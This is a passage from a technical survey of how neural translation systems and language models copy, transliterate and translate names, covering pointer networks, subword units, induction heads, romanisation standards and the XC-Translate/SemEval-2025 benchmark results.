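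See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, applied this to summaries of news articles, where the input and output are in the same language and a name can nearly always stand as it is. For each candidate word w, their model mixes two distributions:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × A(w)

P_vocab(w) is the probability the model assigns to w from its word list, and A(w) is the sum of the attention weights on all occurrences of w in the source. At each step, the model computes a new value of p_gen, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between generating and copying.

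Suppose the article is about Muhammadu Buhari, whose surname is not on the word list. The model sets p_gen to 0.3, and the two occurrences of "Buhari" in the article have attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. With some made-up values for two other words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | P_vocab(w) | A(w) | P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhari | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| he | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.12 |
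| Nigeria | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.10 |

"Buhari" wins easily, though the model could never have generated it from the list.

See and colleagues' comparison model, which had attention but no copying, replaced the name of Nigeria's president, Buhari, with two unknown-word symbols. It made a worse mistake when summarizing a tennis report, saying that Andy Murray had beaten Bedene, another player mentioned in the article, instead of Dominic Thiem. "Bedene" was on the model's word list and "Thiem" was not, so this is an early case of silent substitution. The model also often replaced rare words with more common ones when both were on the list. The copy network got Buhari and Thiem right.

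Attention alone copies poorly because the model still has to produce each word from a representation of its meaning, and an unfamiliar name has little meaning to represent. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, give the example of a greeting from someone called Chandralekha. A polite reply has to repeat the name, whether or not the system has encountered it before. In their copy network, copying and generating compete directly for probability, without a separate p_gen. They tested it on strings of random symbols, where meaning can't help. When the task was to reproduce one random string inside a fixed pattern, a model with attention got 69.4% of outputs exactly right and the copy network got 93.7%. With two strings, the scores were 2.6% and 77.5%.

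In *Pointing the Unknown Words*, Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016) trained a translation network to choose at each step between writing a word from its vocabulary and pointing to a word in the source. The BLEU score from English to French rose from 20.19 to 23.76. A word in neither the vocabulary nor the source still came out as the unknown symbol, unless a dictionary could supply it from the source word. Copying alone therefore can't turn 林巧稚 into "Lin Qiaozhi", because those letters are not in the Chinese sentence.

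Copy networks also copied too much. See and colleagues' final model reproduced whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries. The model's p_gen, the probability of generating a word rather than copying one, settled at about 0.53 during training but averaged only 0.17 when the model wrote summaries on its own.

### Spelling names from subword units

Byte pair encoding, which cuts rare words into familiar pieces, removed the need for a special symbol for unknown words. Names were one of the reasons for adopting it. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) argued that a competent translator can translate many words they have never seen, and that a model could do so too by working with parts of words. Such a model can copy the pieces of a name into German, or learn which Cyrillic letters correspond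 to them in Russian.

The evaluation used F1 to measure accuracy on words absent from the training text. F1 combines the share of the correct words that a system produces with the share of its output words that are correct. The comparison system used whole words and copied any word missing from its dictionary.

| Direction | Whole words, with copying | Best byte pair encoding system |
|---|---|---|
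| English to German | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| English to Russian | 6.6% | 18.3% |

Plain copying was slightly better than subwords for translation into German, because many of the unseen words were names and the two languages share an alphabet. Copying almost never works for translation into Russian, and there subwords nearly tripled the score to 18.3%, which is still low.

Some of the new errors came from how the tokenizer split words. For *rakfisk*, a Norwegian fish dish, the correct Russian begins with *rak*, but one system wrote *prafisk*. Sennrich and colleagues traced the extra *p* to training pairs in which the tokenizer had split the English and Russian forms at different points, so the model learned to match *rak* with *pra*. Another system, whose tokenizer learned its splits from both languages together, split words more consistently and spelled this one correctly.

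Subwords also let a model carry over words that it should translate. "Asinine situation" became *Asinin-Situation* in German, as if "asinine" were a loanword, instead of *dumme Situation*. The older system had left "asinine" in English, which a German reader would at least recognise as foreign. Subwords greatly increased the number of names a system could attempt, but they also made its failures harder to notice, because a wrong form such as *prafisk* looks like a word, while an unknown symbol is useless but obvious.

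### Attention heads that copy

Today's language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds information to that list. Attention heads, small units of which a model has hundreds or thousands, add some of this information. Each head gives weights to the earlier tokens, gathers information from those with high weights (the tokens it "attends to"), and adds it to the current token's list.

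Some heads specialise in repetition. Take a text in which the name Emilee, split into *Emi* and *lee*, has already occurred once, and the model has just written *Emi* again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how two heads in different layers produce the rest of the name:

1. At the first occurrence, one head adds a note to *lee* that the token before it was *Emi*.
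2. At the second *Emi*, a head in a later layer searches for a token with such a note, finds *lee*, and raises its probability as the next token.

The second head, called an induction head, uses no information about Emilee because it only looks for what followed the current token the last time that token appeared.

There is good evidence that models depend on these heads for copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all the induction heads in three models that had been predicting patterns in made-up token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The paper also notes that copying is difficult when a token has several continuations in one text, such as *San* followed by both *Francisco*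 and *Diego*. The same problem arises in an article about both Lin Qiaozhi, the obstetrician, and Lin Huiyin, the architect, where the model needs more context than the token *Lin* to choose the right name.

Dedicated copying components have also returned. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a copy head to transformers with 1.7 billion parameters and tests them on random sequences that appear twice, where the model can predict the second half only by copying the first. The modified models copied better than ordinary ones. On sequences of 128 tokens, they had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15, apparently because the copy head was doing the copying instead.

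### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

Induction heads explain how a model can repeat a name but not how it can translate one, since the translation may share no tokens with the source. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second group of heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copies whole words or names by their meaning. They call the more familiar kind token induction heads. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

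The researchers searched for concept heads by transplanting the output of one head at a time from one prompt to another. For example, the tokenizer splits the bird name "waxwing" into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. The first prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final *w*, so a model can predict *ax* by copying. The second prompt is the same except that other random tokens replace its first half, leaving no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers took a head's output just before the final *w* in the first prompt, inserted it at the same position in the second, and measured whether *ax* became more likely as the token after the final *w*. A head that only copied the next token would have promoted *w* from that position, so a head that promotes *ax* is probably carrying the whole word.

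They found the token heads in a similar way, but used random tokens instead of words and measured the very next token. Few heads ranked near the top of both lists. The two groups also attend to different places. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token and concept heads to its last, where models tend to gather information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing its output with its average output on ordinary text. The model had to complete the second of two parallel lists, for example a list of French words followed by their English translations. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

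| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words | accuracy falls | little effect |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | accuracy falls | little effect |
| Copying random tokens | little effect | copying fails |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

The model can copy English words by token or by meaning, so it can still convey them if one method fails. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated, changing "in many cases" to "many times", for instance.

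Another transplant showed that the concept heads carry meanings that are not tied to one language. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". A different group of heads influenced the output language. When the researchers transplanted these heads' output from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model gave the right word in English instead of Russian.

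The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo, disabling the concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens. In Pythia, disabling the token heads also hurt translation, perhaps because Pythia had much less training and the two functions had not fully separated. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) also reports copying behaviour consistent with two routes.

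### Which route an unfamiliar name takes

The "words" used to find the concept heads were 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts about people and things such as the bassist Paul Chambers, so the heads evidently help to copy names as units. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) also found that induction heads in Llama-2-7b attend to country names when a sentence repeats them. But Feucht and colleagues used ordinary words and random tokens when they disabled the heads, and they did not compare familiar names with unfamiliar ones.

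A reasonable inference is that a model must rely mainly on the token route to copy an unfamiliar name exactly. The concept route needs a representation of the whole name, and a model that has learned nothing about the name has little from which to build one. The name is then like a string of random tokens, which the models could not copy without their token heads. The comparison is imperfect because most unfamiliar names contain familiar pieces, and the surrounding text may reveal, for example, that the bearer is a Chinese doctor. A model could build a partial representation from such clues, but it would fit many people and could not by itself determine the spelling.

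This suggests how a silent substitution might arise. Feucht and colleagues compare their models to patients with deep dyslexia, who understand written words but cannot read them letter by letter. One patient read CANARY as "parrot". If the token route fails on a name while the concept route supplies "Chinese woman, twentieth century, surname Lin", the model might well write the name of the more famous architect. However, none of these studies traces a wrong name to this cause.

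Transliteration doesn't fit neatly into either route, because the output has different tokens from the source but must preserve the sound and not just the meaning. Some evidence suggests that models romanise words internally before writing them in another script. The task is easier when the prompt already contains the right foreign form, perhaps from a search, because the model can copy it token by token.

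### Exact copying in court judgments

The best recent figures for copying names in real documents come from *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026). Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, has about 830,000 speakers and is written in the Latin alphabet. India's higher courts issue judgments in English, which many of the people involved cannot read. The researchers trained Meta's translation model NLLB-200 (1.3 billion parameters) on 11,522 sentence pairs from judgments and tested it on 1,000 others.

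The human translators had copied 842 mentions of names and similar items unchanged. The model copied 814 of them exactly (96.7%), corrupted 15 and dropped 13. It also preserved 203 of 208 abbreviations (97.6%), such as IPC for Indian Penal Code.

Singh and colleagues describe several patterns among the corrupted forms:

- "District Councils" became "District Council". In a judgment this can change which body the court is referring to.
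- "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" became "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973". This is the statute's official title, so it identifies the same law, but it is not the form the court used.
- "Practices" became "Practises", a small drift in spelling.

At an error rate of 3.3%, a judgment with 50 such mentions would contain one or two errors on average. The rate for unfamiliar names alone could be higher, because the 842 items include case numbers and dates, and the study does not separate rare names from common ones. But NLLB-200 dates from 2022 and is very small by current standards, so a leading model of 2026 may do considerably better. The shared alphabet made the task easier, and the study provides no evidence about copying between scripts, where the model must first decide whether to copy at all.

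### Copying too much and translating too much

A model that has learned both to copy and to translate can choose the wrong one. It can copy a word it should translate, as early subword systems did with "asinine", or translate a name it should copy, such as by rendering the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes literally.

Singh and colleagues found both errors in the legal vocabulary of the same judgments. The professional translators almost always kept the English terms "court", "affidavit" and the abbreviations for statutes, but they kept "accused" only 8.5% of the time and "conviction" 5%, and otherwise used Mizo words. The model made the same choice as the translator in 150 of 230 test sentences with legal terms. In 50 it left a term such as "evidence" in English where the translator had used Mizo, and in 19 it did the opposite, for example replacing "affidavit" with a Mizo word.

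This model made more errors by copying too much than by translating too much. Translating too much can do more damage, because the replacement may have a different meaning. In five sentences, the model chose a Mizo word that changed the legal sense, such as a word meaning "troublemaker" in place of "accused". It also turned "P.W.1", a court's label for a particular witness, into a Mizo phrase, which makes the witness harder to find in the English record.

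Standard scores can hide excessive copying. The model's BLEU score was 34.1 on sentences chosen for their abbreviations and 32.2 on those with names of statutes, but 19.7 on those with legal terms. Singh and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the metric, which rewards any string that matches the reference. A system can therefore score well on sentences full of names and numbers without translating the rest properly.

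In their view, the human translators kept English wherever a Mizo word could have left doubt about what the term referred to. A court or statute has a fixed identity, whereas a translator can describe a conviction in any language. Singh and colleagues suggest giving models a list of terms to keep, which would help with courts and statutes because their number is limited. But no list can include every person, company and film. When a name isn't on the list, the model has to work out from the context that the words are a name at all, which is hardest when the name is made of ordinary words.

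## Transliteration and what it loses

When readers don't know the script of a name, the usual alternative to copying it is to transliterate it, by its letters or by its sounds. *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (Doc 9303), the passport standard of the UN aviation agency ICAO, uses "transliteration" only for a strict one-to-one conversion of letters, and "transcription" for a looser conversion based on sound.

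A transcription depends on the reader's language. The Persian poet عمر خيام is Omar Khayyam in English but Omar Chajjam in German, because German spells the same sounds differently. Pinyin is also a transcription, since it spells the sounds of Chinese characters, which are not letters. Translation, as in "Forest Clever-Childlike", ignores both letters and sounds. Most research on language models uses "transliteration" for both letter-based and sound-based conversion.

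### One name through two official systems

The Arabic name محمد, usually Muhammad or Mohammed in English, has four letters, all consonants. Written Arabic normally omits short vowels and the sign that doubles a consonant. The table shows how the name appears in American library catalogues, which follow the Library of Congress's *Arabic Romanization Table* (2012), and in capitals in a passport's machine-readable lines.

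| Arabic letter | Library catalogue | Machine-readable passport lines |
|---|---|---|
| م | m | M |
| ح | ḥ | XH |
| م | m | M |
| د | d | D |
| Whole name | Muḥammad | MXHMD |

The letters in the library scheme give only *mḥmd*. The cataloguer has to know the name, or look it up, to add three vowels and double the second *m*. The passport scheme leaves out the vowels and the doubling. It is limited to the letters A to Z, so it uses X to show that the next one or two letters represent a single Arabic letter.

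A program can recover محمد exactly from MXHMD by reading it as M, XH, M and D. A reader can also recover the Arabic from the library form by dropping the short vowels and reducing the double *m* to one. But this depends on the dot under the *h*, because a plain *h* represents a different Arabic letter, ه. Newspapers leave out the dot, so a reader can't tell from "Muhammad" alone which letter the original had.

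Losing vowel length can merge two different names. حميد has a long second vowel and حامد a long first one. They are written Ḥamīd and Ḥāmid in a library and XHMYD and XHAMD in a passport, but both are Hamid in ordinary English. A model that translates an English article about a Hamid into Arabic has to choose between the two names.

Even the passport scheme can lose distinctions between spellings. Writers may include or omit the Arabic doubling sign, so Abbas appears in ICAO's examples as both EBBAS and EBAS. For Russian, the scheme turns both И and Й into I, and Е, Ё and Э into E. Евгений becomes EVGENII, which doesn't show which letter each I stands for.

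Romanised Chinese usually omits tones. Without tone marks, the obstetrician's name, Lín Qiǎozhì, is spelled the same as 林乔治 (Lín Qiáozhì), whose given name is the Chinese form of George. Even with tone marks, the different surnames 张 and 章 are both written Zhāng. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration in language processing, warns that romanising Chinese removes information about meaning and can make models perform worse.

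### Why there are several standards

Libraries need names in a form that staff can read and file. According to the Library of Congress, romanised records let staff order, shelve and lend books even when the catalogue software can't display the original script. But a conversion table can't supply unwritten vowels, and the Library of Congress found that cataloguers disagreed about them even in common names. MELA's *Arabic Romanization*, a guide from an association of Middle East librarians, has cataloguers check doubtful words in one specified dictionary, then a second, and take the first form found there. So even an official system relies on reference books for names its users don't know.

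Passport officials need the same name to produce the same string every time. ICAO counts 32 Latin spellings of محمد in use, and 256 for the full name of the medieval physician Abu Bakr Muhammad ibn Zakariya al-Razi, even when only a few of its other parts vary. According to Keesing Technologies, a trade publisher, this variation made it very hard for security agencies to track criminals and terrorists. A task force on the problem decided in 2007 that only a true letter-by-letter conversion would solve it. Such conversion can produce ugly spellings. ICAO allows the Spanish surname Cañon to become CANXXON, to distinguish it from Canon, and admits that this may lead to complaints. The part of the passport meant for human readers can still use the spelling Mohammed.

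Mapmakers need one form per place that the country itself accepts, so the United Nations Group of Experts on Geographical Names (UNGEGN) has a working group that considers romanization systems proposed by national bodies, as PCGN's *Romanization systems* (2014) describes. The UN approved a system for Arabic in 1972 and a new one in 2017, which it recommends only for countries that officially adopt it. Interscript, a collection of conversion tables, notes partial use in Jordan, Oman and Saudi Arabia. UNGEGN's *Romanization of Arabic geographical names* (2025), a paper submitted to the group, argues for a single system and reports that having so many competing systems has made people doubt their usefulness. Even a tiny difference between systems can make an exact search fail. For example, the 1972 system writes Muḩammad with a cedilla where libraries use a dot.

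No single romanisation scheme serves every purpose. When the standards body ISO (2023) revised its rules for Persian, it included strict levels, which are fully reversible, and a modified level, which is not reversible but shows whether certain letters act as vowels or consonants. A model asked for "the official romanisation" of a name therefore also needs to know what the text is for.

### Learning when to transliterate

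A translation system must also decide which words to transliterate. Hermjakob, Knight and Daumé (2008), in *Name Translation in Statistical Machine Translation*, worked on an Arabic–English system that translated a list of eight composers as "musicians such as Bach", dropping the other seven. The obvious repair was to find the names, transliterate them and translate everything else. Many researchers had tried this, and it typically made translations worse, for several reasons:

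- Programs that look for names make mistakes, and the system then transliterates ordinary words.
- Some names need a mixture, such as *jnub kalyfurnya*, where the first word means "Southern" and the second is California.
- The translation system often knows common names already, and the transliterator may replace a correct form with a worse one.
- Treating a name separately breaks up longer phrases. When the system handled Li Peng on his own, it sometimes chose the wrong translation for his title, "Premier".

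Hermjakob and colleagues instead trained a program to predict which words the transliterator would handle well. They took millions of Arabic sentences with English translations and marked each Arabic word that had a similar-sounding counterpart in the English. They then removed the English and trained the program to predict the marks from the Arabic alone, using the neighbouring words. For example, *aljzyre* can mean the broadcaster Al Jazeera or "the peninsula". In 3,193 of the 3,327 cases where the word for "Korean" followed it, only "Korean" had a similar-sounding counterpart in the English, so the program learned to leave *aljzyre* for translation in that context. After correction for errors in the answer key, 92.1% of the words the program marked were right, and it marked 95.9% of the words it should have.

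The transliterator searched for existing spellings. It reduced an Arabic word to a skeleton of consonants, such as *rmnnf*, retrieved English words with the same skeleton from a list of 3.4 million, then ranked them by frequency and closeness of sound. For *rmnnf*, the candidates included Rachmaninov, Rachmaninoff and Armenonville. The translation system considered these suggestions only for rarer words and could still reject them.

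The share of correct names rose from 87.8% to 89.7% on 1,730 test names. The gain was larger for people's names, from 77.8% to 81.9%, but among 58 names of geographical features and similar locations, the number correct fell from 43 to 41. Four professional translators scored between 85.0% and 91.8%, and the system beat three of them. Three of the four translators turned Ravel into Rafael or Raphael in the sentence about composers.

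A transliterator that chooses from a list is good at finding names like Rachmaninoff, whose English spelling does not follow from the Arabic letters. It works less well for names missing from the list, because it may offer a similar name from the list instead. Current language models don't use the separate components, but they have to make the same decision about each word.

### Rules by type of name

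A simpler approach is to decide by type of name. *Improving the Quality of MT Output using Novel Name Entity Translation Scheme* (Bhalla, Joshi and Mathur, 2013) describes an English–Punjabi system that transliterated people's names and a "miscellaneous" class syllable by syllable. It looked up places and organisations in a store of known translations, and transliterated those it could not find. The store gave "Indian Institute of Technology" its natural Punjabi word order, which ordinary machine translation got wrong.

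Accuracy was 88.9% for people and miscellaneous names and 85.1% for places and organisations. One error was in the surname Arora. Punjabi has two letters that English spells with *r*. The English spelling doesn't show which one is correct, and the system chose the wrong one.

The rule runs into trouble with names that cross types:

| Name | What the rule suggests | Usual English form |
|---|---|---|
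| 中山大学, a university in Guangzhou | Organisation, so translate | Sun Yat-sen University |
| Москва, a Russian cruiser | Place, if the program takes it for the city, so translate as Moscow | Moskva |
| 成龙, an actor's stage name | Person, so transliterate as Cheng Long | Jackie Chan |

Only half of the university's name can be translated. 大学 means "university", but 中山 (Zhongshan) is a name of the politician Sun Yat-sen. If a model applies the rule to each part, it gets "Zhongshan University", which is traceable but doesn't show whom the university honours. The same word can also need different treatment for a ship and a city, as with the cruiser, so the rule works only if the program identifies the type correctly. The actor's stage name means "become a dragon". Transliterating it is better than translating it, but most English readers won't recognise "Cheng Long".

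Using the type of name to decide whether to transliterate is a reasonable default for ordinary people. For longer names, it works better when the model considers the type of each part. But a model can't tell from the type alone that a particular person or thing already has another name in English.

### How automatic transliteration is built and scored

Transliteration programs usually learn from pairs of spellings. In *Design Challenges in Named Entity Transliteration*, Merhav and Ash (2018) collected pairs from Wikidata, a multilingual database linked to Wikipedia. Their first collection included the titles of songs and books, but many of those pairs were translations, so they kept only the names of people. They split full names into single words and trained three kinds of program to convert one string of characters into another.

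They measured the word error rate, the share of names for which the output does not exactly match the answer key. They also checked whether the right spelling was among the program's top three answers. A small transformer gave these results:

| Direction | First answer wrong | All of the top three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 35% | 17% |
| English to Hebrew | 44% | 22% |
| English to Arabic | 45% | 24% |
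| English to Japanese katakana | 51% | 29% |
| Arabic to English | 75% | 57% |

The high error rate from Arabic to English makes sense, since the program has to supply the missing vowels. But that row comes from a different dataset with far fewer training examples, so the direction may not explain all of the difference.

These rates also overstate the number of bad spellings. For the four directions out of English, the key contained only the most frequent form of each name, so legitimate variants counted as errors. In a study by Hermjakob and colleagues, changing the key alone raised their system's score from 80.4%, which was below all four professional translators, to 89.7%. They corrected the key and accepted any spelling of an Arabic name that was at least a fifth as common as the dominant one.

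More recent systems adapt general-purpose language models. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a system based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that converts Hindi in Latin letters back into Devanagari. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the correct text was 0.89 by characters and 0.63 by words. It outperformed IndicXlit, a specialised transliteration model. The word score is lower partly because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. Both scores cover full sentences, so accuracy on rare names could be lower, but the leading models of 2026 are much stronger than Llama 3.1.

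Converting a name back to its original script is hard because few people follow a standard when they type. A conversion table that can reverse a passport line is unreliable for names people spell by ear. Gharami and colleagues cite a 2014 study of social media in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their posts in Latin letters, and they show that one phrase can have many spellings. To prepare their model for this variation, they had Gemini generate 150,000 examples of casual spelling.

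### Latin letters in a model's middle layers

Language models often seem to represent words in Latin letters internally before they write them in another script. The evidence comes from a technique called the logit lens. Normally, a model turns only its last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers, which suggests what the model would write if it stopped there.

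Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2 7B translate the French word *porte* ("door") into Hindi. Pieces of *darwaza*, the Hindi word in Latin letters, appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the word appeared in Devanagari. *RomanLens*, their paper, reports this "latent romanisation" in six of the seven languages measured. The exception was Chinese, probably because its characters don't spell out sounds and models have plenty of Chinese training text. Even in the other six languages, the effect is intermittent. In most of them, romanised tokens appeared in a given layer at most about 1% of the time for a word's first token, and up to 20% for its last.

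*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) found the effect more often in transliteration than in the earlier study's tasks, even when neither script was Latin. When Llama-2-13B converted *kaduva*, the Malayalam word for tiger, into Devanagari, the Latin-script pieces *ka*, *adu* and *va* appeared partway through.

They also looked for the attention heads that control which script the model writes in. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on Hindi prompts in Latin letters and, at every step, replaced the output of five heads with the same heads' output from a Devanagari version of the prompt. The model switched to Devanagari every time. Switching the other way was less reliable. Disabling ten heads during Devanagari prompts made the model switch to Latin letters in 20% of cases, which supports their view that Latin is its default script.

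The experiments do not show that a model loses the distinctions that Latin letters fail to make, such as the one between the two Punjabi *r*-like letters. A layer's output can contain far more information than the one token that the logit lens displays, and Gurgurov and colleagues caution that the lens shows what is readable in a layer, not what causes the final output. Both studies mainly used common words instead of rare names. The result for Chinese also gives no reason to think that a model passes through pinyin when it writes a Chinese name.

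### Transliteration as the safe middle course

For a private person called Zhang Wei, transliteration is a largely safe compromise between copying the name in a script that readers may not know and guessing at a version they might recognize. The model needs no information about him, and a reader who knows Chinese can work back to a short list of possible characters.

The argument is weaker for names that originated in the target language. A Chinese article may mention 莎士比亚, which is Shashibiya in pinyin and Shakespeare in English. A reader could easily take Shashibiya for a Chinese writer. Hermjakob and colleagues point out that most Western names have only one correct spelling. Their example is the American senator Jon Kyl, whose name a model can't distinguish from "John Kyle" using rules for converting Arabic letters.

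Choosing among spellings can itself be a guess. An Arabic report that names an unknown man as محمد gives no basis for preferring Mohamed to Muhammad. The choice matters mainly on official forms, where the spelling has to match his other documents. The risk is greater with an unfamiliar Arabic name, because the model may also invent the vowels, and the result will look just as authoritative as a familiar spelling.

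A strictly reversible spelling adds nothing to the original, but few readers would recognise MXHMD as Muhammad, and strict letter-by-letter conversion produced "Hréstos" for Christos Konstantinidis. In most documents it is more practical to give a readable form and add the original script at first mention, as in "Hamid (حامد)". The original script preserves the vowel length and exact consonants that the English spelling loses, and a later translator or search engine can work from it directly.

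## Names with an established equivalent

Copying, transliteration and word-for-word translation all derive the foreign form from the name itself, so none can produce a title that a publisher made up. In Italian, J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*, after its narrator, Holden Caulfield. Suppose a model has to translate "What is the plot of *The Catcher in the Rye*?" for an Italian reader. If it copies the English title, the reader can search for it and find the novel, but someone who read *Il giovane Holden* at school may not realise that it is the same book. If it translates the title word for word, as something like *L'acchiappatore nella segale*, the reader is unlikely to recognise it. Literal translation also fails in the other direction, because English readers don't know the novel as *The Young Holden*.

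A literal translation of a title is sometimes correct. German readers know *The Catcher in the Rye* as *Der Fänger im Roggen*, which is literal. The Spanish title, *El guardián entre el centeno* ("the guardian in the rye"), is nearly literal, while the French *L'attrape-cœurs* ("the heart-catcher") drops the rye. A model can't tell from the English title what each country's publisher chose, so it has to have learned the established equivalent or look it up.

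### XC-Translate

Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, built a test for names of this kind, called XC-Translate. They took candidates from Wikidata and kept those that met two conditions:

- The entity had a name in both English and the target language.
- The English name differed by at least 50% from the French, German, Italian and Spanish names, and from word-for-word translations of those names into English.

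They measured the difference by Levenshtein distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. *Munich* becomes *Monaco* with three replacements in six letters, a difference of 50%, but the city would still fail the test because French also writes *Munich*. On a strict reading, *The Catcher in the Rye* would fail too, since its German title translates back into the same English words.

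Each name appears in a few short English questions, such as "How many seasons of *Sweet Magnolias* are available on Netflix?" The Italian translation calls the series *Il colore delle magnolie* ("the colour of magnolias"). The questions have fewer than 25 words, so the name is usually the only hard part. Questions are also less likely than statements to contain false claims. The 2024 paper attributes the questions to human annotators, but *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 generated them from each entity's name and Wikidata description.

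According to both papers, people made the reference translations. At least three native speakers translated each question, and reviewers checked the results. The translators could see the entity's Wikidata names and Wikipedia articles, and were instructed to confirm the name with a web search. They also listed other names that would be acceptable in the sentence.

The version for the 2025 competition has 57,611 items in ten target languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Thai and Turkish. This total counts a question once for each language it appears in. The number of items per language ranges from 4,229 for Thai to 6,676 for German. Artworks, books, films, television series and musical works make up 58% of the items, and people only 11%.

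### M-ETA and COMET

The benchmark's own score is M-ETA, short for Manual Entity Translation Accuracy. It is the share of names that a system renders in an approved form:

M-ETA = (1/N) × Σ I(eᵢ ∈ Eᵢ)

N is the number of names in the test, eᵢ is the system's rendering of name i, and Eᵢ is the list of forms the human translators approved for that name. I(…) equals 1 if the rendering is on the list and 0 otherwise. In practice, a program searches the translated sentence for any of the approved forms.

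Take four titles from XC-Translate's examples, with made-up answers from a model:

| English title | Italian title | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Catcher in the Rye | Il giovane Holden | Il giovane Holden | 1 |
| The Comedy of Terrors | Il clan del terrore | Il clan del terrore | 1 |
| Sweet Magnolias | Il colore delle magnolie | Sweet Magnolias | 0 |
| The Peripheral | Inverso | La periferica | 0 |

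The model got 2 out of 4 right, an M-ETA of 50%. It copied one title and translated another literally, and both count as errors. Copying can still earn credit where the English title is also in use. For *The Comedy of Terrors*, the Wikidata suggestions given to the Italian translators included the English title.

M-ETA ignores the rest of the sentence, so the competition combined it with COMET, a neural network's rating of the whole translation, which depends partly on its similarity in meaning to a human one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

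Overall = 2 × COMET × M-ETA / (COMET + M-ETA)

If the model in the example had a COMET score of 92, its overall score would be 2 × 92 × 50 / (92 + 50) = 64.8, whereas an ordinary average would be 71. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so smooth sentences can't make up for badly translated names.

### Results of the 2025 competition

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. The final ranking for its 2025 task on names included 53 systems from 25 teams. Some systems used the Wikidata number that identifies the name's bearer, which lets a program fetch the foreign name directly. The others had to find the name in the sentence and work out what it referred to. Shi, Basil and colleagues (2025) at the University of Alberta ran GPT-4o with and without the Wikidata number in *UAlberta at SemEval-2025 Task 2*.

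| System | Given the entity's identity? | M-ETA | COMET | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B (Pingan Team) | yes | 89.1 | 94.7 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o with Wikidata names (Alberta) | yes | 88.1 | 95.0 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (Lunar) | yes | 87.3 | 94.7 | 90.7 |
| Wikidata lookup with GPT-4o-mini (SALT) | no | 77.1 | 91.8 | 83.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (Lunar) | no | 62.9 | 91.8 | 74.3 |
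| GPT-4o, prompt only (Alberta) | no | 46.7 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval (RAGthoven) | no | 45.3 | 91.7 | 60.5 |

Access to the right name mattered far more than the choice of model. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.7 to 88.1 when the Alberta team put the Wikidata name in its prompt. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, reached 87.3 when the Lunar team gave its system the entity to look up. Without that information, the team scored 62.9. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what the name refers to.

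COMET scores barely reflect these differences, because a question with the wrong title is still well formed and has almost every word right. SALT's system and RAGthoven's scored 91.8 and 91.7 on COMET, but SALT's got about 32 more names right in every hundred. Alberta's prompt-only GPT-4o had a slightly higher COMET score than SALT's system. COMET and name accuracy have a correlation of 0.80 across all the systems, but Conia and colleagues conclude that COMET is a poor substitute for checking names.

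Scores also vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Alberta's prompt-only GPT-4o scored 57.0 in Spanish, 39.0 in Chinese and 25.3 in Thai. Even with the correct names available, a system built on Gemma 2 scored above 82 in nine languages but only 50.8 in Chinese. The task required traditional Chinese characters, and M-ETA matches exact strings, so correct titles in simplified characters may explain some of the Chinese errors.

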